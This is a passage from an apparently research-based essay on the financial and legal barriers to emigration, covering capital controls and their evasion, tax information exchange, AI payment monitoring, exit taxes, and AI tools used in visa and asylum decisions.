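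The unofficial price of a dollar is a good measure of how much currency controls cost a saver. If the official rate is 100 pesos but the bank has no dollars to sell her, and the street price is 200, she gets half as many dollars as she would at the official rate. Her s is then one half before she pays any fee or fine. At the worst points in 2022 and 2023, a dollar on the street in Argentina cost more than two and a half times the official rate.

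People often move money abroad through trade. An exporter can declare less than he was really paid and leave the difference abroad, and an importer can do the same by declaring too high a price. Researchers estimate this misinvoicing by comparing two countries' records of the same goods. *Capital Flight* (Hu, Lee and Putniņš, 2020) cites an estimate of $201 billion for China in 2014. Such figures are rough, because shipping costs, delays and goods that pass through a third port also make the two records differ.

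A better test is whether the gap in trade records grows when cheating is more profitable. The yuan trades at slightly different rates in mainland China and Hong Kong, so a firm can profit by moving money between them and disguising the transfers as payments for trade. *Faking Trade for Capital Control Evasion* (Liu, Sheng and Wang, 2020) found that the mismatch in trade records between the two places moved with the difference in rates, which shipping costs can't easily explain. This method is mainly open to people who own trading firms, since a salaried engineer, for example, has no invoices to alter.

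### Do the controls hold?

In *Capital Controls*, Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff (2018) reviewed the research and concluded that controls work only in countries with particular characteristics and fail more often than not. But the studies are hard to combine. In an earlier version, Magud and colleagues complained that researchers define success differently and study very different measures, and that Chile and Malaysia dominate the evidence.

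Malaysia imposed its controls in September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. It fixed the exchange rate and made foreign investors wait a year before taking the proceeds of share sales out of the country. The economy recovered quickly, but so did those of South Korea and Thailand, which had accepted IMF programmes instead. Rodrik and Kaplan argue in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* that when Malaysia acted, the crisis was already easing in those two countries but still getting worse in Malaysia. They therefore compared the countries at the same stage of the crisis rather than on the same date, and found that Malaysia recovered faster than countries under IMF programmes, with smaller falls in employment and real wages.

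Critics at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, say the controls mostly shielded a corrupt government and that Malaysia then struggled to attract foreign direct investment. There is some evidence that the controls helped the government's allies. In *Cronyism and Capital Controls* (2003), Simon Johnson and Todd Mitton estimate that firms close to the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, gained about $5 billion in market value that September, and that roughly a third of the gain came from their connections. The controls could have both sped up the recovery and helped the prime minister's friends. This debate has little bearing on emigrants, because the most disputed rules concerned foreign investors.

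China's record is more relevant to a family that wants to leave. Each citizen may buy foreign currency worth $50,000 a year. After the government devalued the yuan in August 2015, many people and companies tried to get money out. China's official reserves fell from nearly $4 trillion in mid-2014 to about $3 trillion by January 2017. Capital flight accounted for only part of the fall, because companies were also repaying foreign debts and the dollar's rise reduced the value of reserves held in other currencies. But Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 billion left China disguised as travel spending in 2015 and $123 billion in 2016, about 1 per cent of the country's economy each year.

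The government left the quota at $50,000 but enforced it more strictly. From January 2017 buyers had to explain in more detail what the currency was for, and officials delayed many companies' foreign purchases. Reserves rose that year, partly because the dollar weakened, but evidently also because the stricter checks let much less money get around the quota.

A couple who sell a flat for $500,000 would need five years to move the money within their two quotas, even if officials accepted their reasons. China has a separate procedure for emigrants to transfer what they own, but they have to apply and prove they have paid their taxes. The government learns from these applications who plans to leave, as East Germany's did.

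Russia tried much blunter controls after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It ordered exporters to sell 80 per cent of their foreign earnings, limited withdrawals of foreign cash and stopped residents from sending money to their own accounts abroad. The rouble fell sharply, then recovered within weeks. It would probably have recovered somewhat without the controls, because imports had collapsed and oil and gas earnings were high.

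By July 2022, Russia allowed an individual to send up to $1 million a month abroad, and its central bank removed the limit for citizens in December 2025. Net private outflows in 2022 still came to more than $200 billion, although that figure includes debt repayments and export earnings that companies left abroad. For many ordinary emigrants, foreign restrictions were a bigger obstacle than Russian ones. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business, and the European Union barred its banks from taking deposits above €100,000 from most Russians without EU residence. As a result, even Russians who opposed the war could be free to send their savings abroad but unable to find a bank willing to take them.

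### Bitcoin and stablecoins

Bitcoin has no central bank or company that can refuse a payment. A stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, does have an issuer, but its holder doesn't need a dollar account. Both can cross a border in minutes. Buying either one with local money and selling it abroad is harder, because this usually means using an exchange that checks customers' names.

Someone leaving can move savings abroad by buying tokens if neighbours have them to sell, and this may not reduce what the country as a whole holds. If a Nigerian engineer buys stablecoins from a neighbour, the engineer now owns something abroad and the neighbour no longer does. The central bank misses out on dollars only if the neighbour earned the tokens from exports or received them from relatives overseas.

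Hu and colleagues made one of the first direct measurements of capital flight from China through Bitcoin. Bitcoin's public ledger records every transaction without names, so they grouped addresses that seemed to belong to one user and identified many that belonged to exchanges. They counted a user's trades as flight on any day when the user was a net buyer on Chinese exchanges and a net seller on foreign ones. Between September 2011 and February 2018, these trades totalled $4.6 billion, or 28 per cent of the dollar volume they could observe on Chinese exchanges. Cases that appeared to involve a go-between added about $1.5 billion.

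These users bought more Bitcoin when it was expensive in China and when uncertainty about Chinese economic policy increased. Some may have been traders profiting from price differences, but such traders would have sold in China when the price there was high. Chen and Sarkar (2022) used prices instead of the ledger and reached a similar conclusion for 2014 to 2016. When their measure of capital controls rose, Bitcoin became more expensive in China and cheaper on foreign exchanges.

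The estimate of $4.6 billion is probably too low, because the known addresses covered only about 12 per cent of the volume that exchanges reported. Scaling it up to the full reported volume gives about $38 billion, which may be too high because exchanges sometimes exaggerated their volume. Even $38 billion is less than half of the disguised travel spending estimated for 2015 alone. The trades almost stopped after March 2017, as China prepared to close its Bitcoin exchanges.

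The South China Morning Post reported in 2020 that more than $50 billion in tokens had left China-based addresses within a year, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. PYMNTS's *$50B In Cryptocurrency Moved Out Of China* adds that Chainalysis considered this the absolute maximum that could have been capital flight, because traders were also moving tokens between exchanges to speculate.

*Decrypting New Age International Capital Flows* (Graf von Luckner, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2023) has better evidence on smaller savers. It uses 128 million trades from LocalBitcoins and Paxful, two websites where people bought Bitcoin from one another in 163 currencies. When a purchase of 0.01851503 Bitcoin, for example, is shortly followed by a sale of exactly the same amount, it suggests that someone was using Bitcoin to move money rather than hold it. At least 11 per cent of trades fit this pattern,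 and in nearly 90 per cent of those the parties were in different countries. Countries with strict controls appeared far more often than their size would suggest.

The true share is likely higher, because the method misses anyone who waited, split the sum or kept part of it. The researchers also inferred this from a power cut in Venezuela that interrupted trading from one side. The average trade was only $148, though, and the total over five years was $19 billion. Many of these payments must have been money sent to relatives. For a family moving the price of a flat, finding enough sellers would have been a bigger problem than the sites' fees of about 1 per cent on each side. LocalBitcoins closed in 2023.

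*A Primer on Bitcoin Cross-Border Flows* (Cerutti, Chen and Hengge, 2024) covers both transactions on the public ledger and trades on exchanges' own books, and the flows on exchanges' books seem to respond to incentives to avoid capital controls. *DeFiying Gravity?* (Auer, Lewrick and Paulick, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tracks Bitcoin, the token Ether and two large stablecoins across 184 countries. Their cross-border flows peaked at about $2.6 trillion in 2021. Speculation explains much of the flows in Bitcoin and Ether, while stablecoin flows and small Bitcoin payments are more closely related to practical needs such as cheaper remittances.

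*Decrypting Crypto* (Reuter 2025), an IMF paper, uses machine learning to guess which region a wallet belongs to, partly from the hours when its owner is active. It covers stablecoin transactions worth $2 trillion in 2024. Relative to GDP, flows were largest in Latin America and the Caribbean, at 7.7 per cent, and in Africa and the Middle East, at 6.7 per cent. It is not known how much of this was capital flight. A government that has exchange records as well as the public data Reuter used should be able to locate anonymous wallets more accurately.

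### Automatic exchange of information

Savings moved abroad may not stay secret. Until the late 2000s, a tax office seeking information about a resident's Swiss account usually had to name the person and already have grounds for suspicion. Under automatic exchange of information, the bank records where each customer is resident for tax and reports the balance, interest and other income to its own tax authority once a year. That authority then sends the data to the customer's country of residence without being asked.

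Most countries exchange data on financial accounts under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014. Exchanges began in 2017 and in 2023 covered more than 134 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion. The United States uses its own system, under which it receives much more data than it sends.

Economists measured the effect using statistics on deposits that residents of one country hold in another country's banks. Menkhoff and Miethe (2019), in *Tax Evasion in New Disguise?*, found that the older agreements, which provided information on request, at first reduced deposits in tax havens but later stopped working, apparently because evaders adapted. Automatic exchange reduced deposits again. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, estimated the fall at about 11.5 per cent. They also found that deposits in the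 United States rose, so some of the money had moved to a large country outside the standard.

A fall in deposits could mean that people paid their taxes, moved the money elsewhere or put it into something that banks don't report. Bomare and Le Guern Herry, who studied British property owned through offshore companies, estimated that about a quarter of the money that left tax havens because of the new rules went into real estate. Even so, the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore evasion had fallen to about a third of its former level in under ten years. Households still kept wealth equal to about 10 per cent of world output offshore. Nearly all of it had once escaped tax, but by 2022 only about a quarter did. This last figure comes from a central scenario and could be far from the true value.

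Under the Common Reporting Standard, account data go to the country where the holder is tax resident, whatever her nationality. While a journalist still lives at home, data about her foreign account go to the government she wants to escape. After she has moved and her bank has recognised her new residence, the data should go to her new country. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia have all joined the standard. Members may use the data only for tax purposes unless the sending country agrees otherwise, but an outsider can hardly check what an interior ministry has seen. Members can stop sending data to a particular country, as Switzerland and the EU states did with Russia after it invaded Ukraine.

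Crypto tokens were a gap in these rules. The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework partly closes it by requiring exchanges and brokers to record their customers' tax residence and report their yearly purchases, sales and transfers. Firms in the EU and the United Kingdom began collecting the data in January 2026, and nearly 50 jurisdictions plan to start sharing it with each other in 2027. Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are among those that chose 2028, and the United States is aiming for 2029. No broker reports the balance of tokens that a person keeps on her own device, but brokers must report how much their customers transfer to such devices. Governments have not yet exchanged any data under the framework, so its effect on capital flight is unknown.

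### Payments as a network

Banks have long monitored payments with fixed rules, such as an alert for any cash deposit above a certain amount. These rules are easy to explain to a customer or a court, but they also flag many innocent people. Bankers commonly say that over 90 per cent of such alerts lead to no further action.

Suppose twelve accounts each make an ordinary payment to a different person abroad, and all twelve recipients then pay the same seller of a house. No single payment breaks a rule, but the twelve routes meet at the seller in a network where accounts are points and payments are lines. A graph neural network, a common type of AI model for network data, starts with a few numbers about each account, such as its age and usual payment size. It then adjusts each account's numbers using those of the accounts it exchanges payments with. After two rounds, an account's numbers include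 information from accounts two payments away, and the model uses them to score how suspicious the account is.

The BIS tested network methods in Project Aurora (2023), using artificial payment data in which the researchers knew who the launderers were. Analysis that combined data across banks and countries found up to three times as many launderers as banks applying rules to their own data, with up to 80 per cent fewer false alarms. AI accounts for only part of this improvement, because the combined analysis used more data as well as a different method. Better models also don't settle the legal and political questions about sharing data.

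Project Hertha (2025), a later trial with the Bank of England, tested what a payment system could add to banks' own checks, using simulated data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. With the system's help, banks found 12 per cent more illicit accounts, and 26 per cent more when the criminals behaved in ways the banks had not seen before. These gains are useful but much smaller than Aurora's best figures, probably because the banks in Hertha started with better tools.

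Results on real transactions are weaker. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber et al., 2019) trained several models on about 200,000 Bitcoin transactions, some of which the company Elliptic had labelled as legal or illegal. The best model, a fairly conventional one called a random forest, did better than the basic graph neural network. It caught 67 per cent of illegal transactions, and 96 per cent of the transactions it flagged were illegal. But a large criminal marketplace shut down during the test period, and every model did badly afterwards because the illegal transactions no longer resembled those in the training data. Models have improved since, but people who want to avoid notice still change what they do.

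All three trials targeted criminals. There seems to be no published measurement of how much AI reduces evasion of capital controls, or of how often it catches people fleeing persecution. In a network model, though, a family gathering its savings in one foreign account can look much like a gang gathering drug money. A government that wants to stop such families can label similar past cases as offences and train the model on them.

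### Central bank digital currencies

A central bank digital currency is electronic money that is a direct claim on the central bank, like a banknote. In many designs, the central bank or its contractors keep the ledger. China's e-CNY is the largest in use. Russian law required the biggest banks to offer digital roubles from September 2026, and the European Central Bank hopes to issue a digital euro around 2029.

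Such a ledger would bring together payment data that banks now hold separately, as Aurora did to such effect. It could also block transfers that exceed a quota. A digital wallet can immediately refuse a payment that would take someone over a $50,000 limit, whereas a bank that breaks the limit might be caught months later. Designers can reduce the data available to the central operator, as in digital identity systems that keep credentials on a phone. China allows small e-CNY wallets that need only a phone number, though phone numbers there are tied to identities.

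How much a state digital currency adds to financial monitoring depends on what people used before. Chinese banks already apply the foreign exchange quota to each customer, and two private apps already carry most everyday payments, so the e-CNY gives the state little new information about people who had stopped using cash. A government whose citizens still save in banknotes would learn more, if they accepted the new money. Most Nigerians didn't accept their country's digital currency, the eNaira. An IMF study found that 98.5 per cent of its wallets went unused in any given week. People who distrust a government seldom choose to use a currency it can track, so it would have to restrict cash or pay wages in digital money to get them to use it.

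### Exit taxes

Some governments let people move their savings abroad but tax them when they leave. An exit tax usually treats a person who moves abroad as if she had sold her assets on the day she left. Norway taxes the resulting paper gains at 37.8 per cent above 3 million crowns, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). An owner whose shares had risen by 10 million crowns would therefore owe about 2.65 million, even if she had sold none. Belgium's 10 per cent exit tax took effect in January 2026, making Belgium the seventeenth country with such a tax, according to *The 17 Countries With Exit Taxes* by IMI, a trade publication for people who buy residence abroad. *Is the New Belgian Exit Tax for Migrating Individuals Compatible* (Deprince and Wouters, 2026) examines whether the tax fits EU law on the freedom to set up business in another member state.

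How much of a barrier the tax is depends on its details. Crowdfund Insider's *EU Looks at Exit Taxes that May Deter Wealth Migration* (2026) describes a study for the European Commission. Spain waives the tax for people who return within five years without having sold their assets. Sweden charges nothing at departure but can tax gains on shares for ten years afterward. People with ordinary savings rarely owe the tax, because cash in a bank has no paper gain and most countries exempt small holdings.

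A government can turn an exit tax into a means of confiscation. In December 1931, before Hitler came to power, the president of Weimar Germany issued an emergency decree that imposed a 25 per cent tax on the wealth of well-off people who moved abroad, in order to slow capital flight during the Depression. The Nazis kept the tax and lowered its threshold, and it fell mainly on Jews who were trying to escape. Revenue rose from about 1 million Reichsmarks in 1932–33 to 342 million in 1938–39. Emigrants' remaining money went into blocked accounts, and they could exchange it for foreign currency only at a discount, which reached about 96 per cent by 1939, so s was close to zero for these refugees.

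### Whether rich people move to avoid tax

When the press reports how many millionaires left a country last year, the figure often comes from Henley & Partners, a firm that sells advice on moving. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance, points out that these figures mainly record where millionaires say on social media that they work. Tax records are better evidence of how many have left.

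In 2018 the United Kingdom ended a tax break on foreign income for foreigners who had lived there for at least 15 of the previous 20 years. Advani, Burgherr and Summers (2025), in *Taxation and Migration by the Super-rich*, compared the 3,200 people affected with similar people who had arrived slightly later and kept the break. The reform reduced the share of income that those affected could keep by 18.9 per cent. Over five years 4.9 per cent of them left because of it, or 0.26 per cent for each 1 per cent lost. Those who stayed paid about 50 per cent more income tax. People with little British income were the most likely to leave. Many leavers kept close ties to the country, and nearly a fifth spent almost as many days there as the rules allowed.

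The reaction was stronger in Norway when it raised its wealth and dividend taxes in 2022. Blandhol (2025) found in *Curbing Tax Flight?* that annual departures rose from 0.2 per cent to more than 2 per cent of households worth over 100 million crowns, while moderately wealthy households hardly reacted. About 40 per cent of the departing households owned firms, whose revenue then fell by 12.6 per cent relative to similar firms.

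The importance of a tenfold increase depends on how long it lasts. If 2 per cent of the very rich left every year for twenty years and nobody replaced them, a third would be gone. If departures returned to normal after one year, 98 per cent would remain. In Britain the emigration rate returned to its old level. Blandhol's data end in 2022, so she uses a model of the economy to estimate the long-run effects. It predicts that revenue from the wealth tax would eventually fall by more than 80 per cent, and that charging owners 1 per cent of their firm's value when they leave would prevent some of the loss. Some people may have left in the first year to get out before new exit rules applied to them, in which case the model overstates the long-run loss.

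Sweden's experience fits the middle of this range. After it abolished its wealth tax, departures among the wealthy fell by about 30 per cent, but few had been leaving each year. The Commission's study found only limited evidence that wealth taxes make the very richest move to another country, according to The Brussels Times' *Wealth taxes face design flaws, compliance gaps, EU study finds*. Crowdfund Insider notes that research on how people respond to exit taxes is also sparse.

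### California's billionaire tax

Moving from California to Florida requires no visa, so it should be the easiest kind of tax migration. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires' wealth, payable over five years and meant mostly for health care. It would have applied to any billionaire resident in the state on 1 January 2026, only about a month after its backers published the final text.

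Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, estimated that the tax would raise about $100 billion. Saez had advised the campaign without pay. They cited research showing that state estate taxes, which average 8.25 per cent for billionaires, reduce by 35 per cent the number of billionaires who die in the states that levy them. If the effect is proportional, a 5 per cent tax known well in advance might drive away 21 per cent of the tax base (5 ÷ 8.25 × 35). They thought the early residence date would prevent most of this loss, because a person has to cut many ties before California accepts that he has left.

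Joshua Rauh and colleagues at the Hoover Institution expected only $40 billion. They excluded six billionaires, worth a combined $536 billion, who had publicly left before the deadline. At 5 per cent, excluding them accounts for about $27 billion of the $60 billion difference. Much of the rest may reflect the timing of the estimates, since Rauh's team used a 2025 list of fortunes, and by July 2026 an AI boom in technology shares had raised the total to $2.3 trillion.

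The two groups also disagree about how much income tax the state would lose afterwards. Rauh's team counted the income tax that departed billionaires would no longer pay and concluded that the state would end up $25 billion worse off. Boll and colleagues estimate that all California billionaires together pay about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax. They calculate that if a quarter of these billionaires left for good, the lost income tax would take 100 years to equal the revenue from the one-time tax. Rauh's result therefore holds only if the early departures were legally valid and permanent, and the tax caused them.

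California voters rejected the proposed wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, so nobody will find out what effect it would have had. *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026) reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets unless another ballot measure undoes the ban, according to *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026).

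Opponents had warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax, and the governor, a Democrat, also called the tax a bad deal for the state. It is hard to separate the effect of the threat to leave from the effect of the money spent advertising it. The billionaires mostly used voice rather than exit, and they could afford to spend heavily on it.

### A household's savings and a managed fortune

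A business owner who fears expropriation has more options under the same laws than an engineer with modest savings. The owner can hold property through companies in several countries, invoice his own foreign subsidiary and pay a lawyer to advise him on which year to move. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) matched leaked files from a Swiss bank and a Panamanian law firm to Scandinavian tax records. The richest 0.01 per cent of households evaded about a quarter of the taxes they owed, compared with about 3 per cent for the whole population. The data predate automatic exchange, which has probably narrowed the gap, but it is easier for a bank to report an account than to report who really owns a chain of companies.

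The engineer has a salary account that his government can already see. He might lose a good part of his savings without breaking any rule or meeting a hostile official, because he did not know that he could have applied for a larger transfer, or that selling his shares a month earlier would have spared him a tax. Specialist advice costs much the same however much the client owns, which is why the wealthy use advisers and most emigrants don't. To take invented figures, if a specialist charges $20,000 and legal planning saves 4 per cent of what a client owns, hiring one makes sense only for clients with more than $500,000. If an AI model prepares the case and a lawyer spends an hour checking it for $500, the threshold drops to $12,500.

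This kind of AI advice can find an allowance that the law already grants, but it can't raise a quota or persuade a foreign bank to accept a refugee. Mistakes also have worse consequences for the engineer than for a professional, who has insurance and a licence to lose. A customer who follows bad advice from software may commit an offence. Where the government can demand a company's chat logs, a question about moving savings abroad may also be the first evidence that someone intends to leave.

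The low-wage worker gains least because she has little money to move. A cheap stablecoin transfer might save her a few dollars each time she sends some home from abroad, which matters more to her than any exit tax.

Tax offices can use the same cheap AI labour. If an audit costs $1,000 of an official's time and recovers on average 2 per cent of the balance, only accounts above $50,000 are worth checking. If software cuts the cost to $20, accounts above $1,000 are worth checking too. Large fortunes were already worth auditing, so most of the people newly at risk of an audit would have savings like the engineer's.

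## Getting into another country

A person with a passport, a ticket and most of her savings may still find no country that will admit her. Many of the estimated 900 million adults who would like to emigrate live in countries, such as Nigeria and Honduras, whose governments do little to stop them. The rich countries of the OECD took in about 6.2 million permanent immigrants in 2024, including some who moved from one member country to another. At that rate, admitting everyone who would like to move would take about 145 years.

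The chance of admission depends heavily on nationality and money. In 2024 the countries of the Schengen area, which have mostly abolished checks at the borders between them, refused about 15 per cent of all applications for short-stay visas, but nearly half of those from Senegal and Pakistan. Refugees have few organised routes. The UN refugee agency estimated that 2.4 million of them needed resettlement in 2024, and about 189,000 were resettled. For people like these, admission is the step most likely to fail, and the destination's government controls it.

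### Visas and social media checks

Visa officers usually decide from documents, so software can do much of the sorting. Canada's immigration department uses a statistical model to pick out routine visitor applications. The model can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. The department has reported that officers assess these cases 87 per cent faster.

The United Kingdom's interior ministry, the Home Office, used an algorithm that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. The campaign group Foxglove brought a legal challenge in 2020, arguing that the algorithm discriminated, and the Home Office stopped using it. Neither country has shown how many people officers wrongly refused because of its software. That would be hard to measure, because nobody can observe whether a refused visitor would have gone home on time.

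The United States also examines what applicants write online. Since 2019 it has required nearly all visa applicants to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. In 2025 it told foreign students, and later skilled workers, to make their profiles public so that officers could read them. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to look for apparent support for Hamas in the accounts of foreign students already in the country.

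A language model can read posts in Dari or Tigrinya, which few consular officers can, but it may mistake a quoted slogan for an endorsement. The government has published no error rates for this screening. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's trials of social media screening lacked criteria for judging whether they worked. Under the rule about public profiles, a student who criticises her government from a locked account has to unlock it while she is still in her home country, where the police can read it too.

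### Airlines and Europe's border database

Airlines do some of the border officers' work. Under EU law, they face fines, typically of €3,000 or more per passenger, for bringing in people without the right papers. Airline staff therefore turn away anyone who lacks a required visa, even someone who would have a strong asylum claim on arrival. Hardly any country issues visas for claiming asylum, and emergency travel documents are rare.

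Carriers now also have to consult the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES), which replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals on short visits to 29 European countries. According to the European Commission's *Entry/Exit System (EES)* (2026), the system records the traveller's name, passport details, fingerprints and face, and the date and place of each crossing, and automatically detects people who overstay. All carriers must register for access, according to *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across EU* by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases.

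The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) officially reached every external crossing point on 10 April 2026, but it still doesn't work everywhere. During the summer, authorities had to switch it off when too many travellers arrived (Macdonald, 2026, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*). A rule that let border posts suspend fingerprint and face collection for up to six hours expired on 6 September. Early reports that day put the average wait at 13 minutes, but travellers in Prague waited two and a half hours (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*).

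Officials then informally allowed nine countries to delay full biometric checks indefinitely (Liang, 2026, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*). In October, airlines and airports proposed six changes, including more registration before travel (Liang, 2026, *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*). According to Commission figures reported by EUbusiness, registering a traveller takes an average of 70 seconds when the system is at full capacity. This excludes queueing time.

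According to The Connexion's *EES*, the Commission credits the system with keeping out 43,728 people since its launch, while about 110 million crossed the borders. That is about four people kept out for every 10,000 who crossed. But EU countries were already refusing entry to roughly 120,000 people a year before the system existed, so most of the 43,728 would probably have been refused without it.

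The reasons for refusal also suggest that biometrics played little part. eu-LISA's *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026) breaks down 19,985 refusals from the first three months of the year. Officers refused 36 per cent because the traveller couldn't justify the purpose and conditions of the visit, and 22 per cent because the traveller had already used up the permitted three months in six. Forged passports, visas and permits accounted for 200 cases, or 1 per cent. The report gives no figures for mistaken face or fingerprint matches. It warns that the automatic calculator of how long people had stayed was unreliable during the rollout, because the system had not recorded every entry and exit.

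Ukrainians received 4,771 of these refusals, Afghans 58 and Syrians 40. The numbers for Afghans and Syrians are low because they need visas, so airlines stop most of them before they reach a passport desk, and many who do arrive cross the border elsewhere or claim asylum.

The EU's planned travel authorisation, ETIAS, would extend checks before departure to people who don't need a visa. They would pay €20 and fill in an online form, and software would compare their answers with police and migration databases and with risk profiles based on traits such as age, nationality and occupation. An official would examine any match. The EU has postponed the launch indefinitely, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). By mid-October there was still no date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a launch in 2026 unlikely. The immigration services firm Newland Chase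 expects it in 2027. ETIAS will be a small nuisance for most tourists. But Venezuelans and Colombians can now fly to Spain without a visa and ask for asylum when they land, and those refused authorisation would be stopped at check-in.

### Deciding asylum claims

An asylum applicant has to persuade officials that she would be in danger at home. In the United Kingdom, an official interviews her, often through an interpreter, then compares the transcript with government notes on conditions in her country. The transcript can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office has tried two AI tools for this work, one that summarises interview transcripts and another that searches and summarises the country notes.

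The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials with and without AI tools. Those with AI summaries spent 23 minutes (32 per cent) less per case reviewing transcripts, and those with an AI search tool spent 37 minutes less looking for country information. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tools. However, the officials logged their own times, and the summary pilot covered only 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The Home Office says these numbers were too small to test fully whether the tool affected some groups of applicants differently.

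A bigger problem with the result for summaries is that technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it, and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore shows only how officials work with checked summaries, and the 23 minutes exclude the specialists' time. Foxglove notes that 90,686 cases were awaiting a first decision at the end of 2024. If the same error rate applied to all of them, about 8,200 summaries would be faulty. Even if the two tools together saved an hour on each of those cases, the total saving would be modest, at about a year's work for 55 people.

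Small errors matter because officials often refuse claims over inconsistencies. If a summary leaves out that the applicant was blindfolded, her failure to describe the building may look suspicious. An official could check the transcript, but the pilot summaries did not show where in it each point came from. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that errors are more likely when the applicant's first language isn't English. But delay also harms applicants, who can wait many months without being able to work, so a reliable tool that shortened the queue would help them.

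The search tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, a web article by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. A minister said in an undated answer that the summary tool was not yet in operational use (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*). In April 2026, an MP asked how the Home Office was monitoring the early use of both tools. The minister Alex Norris replied that officials could not use the summary tool to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

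Critics doubt that this separation holds in practice. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, points out that both tools write new text for officials to consider, which filters the original evidence. The opinion could help applicants challenge decisions made with the tools. But the Home Office doesn't tell applicants when it uses them, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, so few will know they have something to challenge. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation and remedies for people already affected.

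Germany's asylum office uses software that analyses a speech sample to estimate which Arabic dialect an applicant speaks. Its reported error rate in 2018 was about 15 per cent. At that rate, it would contradict about 150 of every 1,000 Syrians who truthfully said where they came from. An official can overrule the software, but those applicants still start with its result counting against them.

### The EU's AI Act

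The EU's AI Act treats much of this software as high-risk, including lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, tools that help examine visa or asylum applications, and systems that identify people at the border. It does not treat software that checks whether a passport is genuine as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must test their accuracy and keep technical records, and the authorities that use them must have a trained person oversee them. Anyone who receives a harmful decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

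These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. AI components of the EU's large databases, including EES and ETIAS, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before August 2027. Software that only performs a preparatory task and does not profile people is exempt. A government could argue that summarising an interview is preparatory, although the legal opinion on the British tools gives good grounds to disagree.

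### What AI offers the applicant

Applicants can also use a language model to search visa rules, draft statements, list the documents they still lack, and practise answering a sceptical interviewer's questions, such as why they waited three months before leaving. Lawyers do all of this, but many applicants can't afford one.

There seems to be no published trial of whether AI help makes people more likely to get a visa or asylum. In US immigration courts, people with lawyers win asylum far more often than people without them. This is only weak evidence of what AI could achieve, because part of the gap arises from lawyers choosing strong cases, and AI can't appear in court or phone a witness.

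There are documented cases of translation errors harming applicants. Rest of World reported in 2023 that an American court had rejected a Pashto speaker's asylum claim because her written statement didn't match her interview. She had said that she went through one event alone, but an automatic translation had changed "I" to "we". In a 2021 test of hospital instructions, Google Translate kept the overall meaning 94 per cent of the time in Spanish, 67.5 per cent in Farsi and 55 per cent in Armenian. Current models are much better, but their quality still varies between languages, and an applicant who can't read English won't see the mistakes.

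Professional help doesn't always prevent such errors. In 2025 a British tribunal found that a barrister for two Honduran sisters seeking asylum had used AI to prepare the case and cited rulings that didn't exist or didn't support his argument. Rehearsing with a model is also risky, because if it adds a plausible detail that makes the story flow, the applicant may fail to repeat it in the interview, and the official will notice the difference.

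The software engineer probably gains most from this help, because he has many skilled-work routes to search and his papers are in order. Stating a complicated case clearly could help the dissident journalist a great deal once she has reached a safe country. The low-wage worker may learn, quickly and for free, that no visa exists for her.

### Mobile internet and the wish to leave

Mobile internet also made information about other countries much easier to get. Adema, Aksoy and Poutvaara (2022) studied its effect in *Mobile Internet Access and the Desire to Emigrate*, using Gallup interviews with 617,402 people in 112 countries and maps of 3G coverage from 2008 to 2018. They compared each of 2,120 districts with itself as coverage grew, adjusting for worldwide changes and the district's own steady trend.

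When mobile internet coverage rose by 10 percentage points, the share of people who wanted to emigrate rose by 0.27 points, and the share planning to do so within a year rose by 0.09 points. On average, 22.0 per cent wanted to leave and only 2.8 per cent had plans. In a country of 10 million adults, going from no coverage to full coverage would therefore lead 270,000 more people to want to emigrate and 90,000 more to plan to do so within a year. These estimates are imprecise, and King's College London's *Better mobile internet access increases desire to emigrate* gives ranges of 56,000 to 486,000 for those wanting to emigrate and 200 to 176,000 for those planning to.

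3G coverage might have spread fastest in places that were changing in other ways, but Adema and colleagues found no sign that the wish to leave was already rising faster in districts about to get 3G. They also predicted each district's 3G growth from the 2G masts it had in 2006, and again found an effect. Another method, which allows the effect to differ between places and years, gave an estimate about twice as large for the effect on the wish to leave.

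The internet's effect was strong among people who knew nobody abroad and absent among those who did. The internet seems to have replaced friends and relatives abroad as a source of information. It also made people feel poorer compared with others and less satisfied with their government, so easier access to information was probably only part of the cause.

Adema and colleagues explain the gap between wanting and going with a simple model. It makes sense for someone to find out about moving if

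θ × G > α

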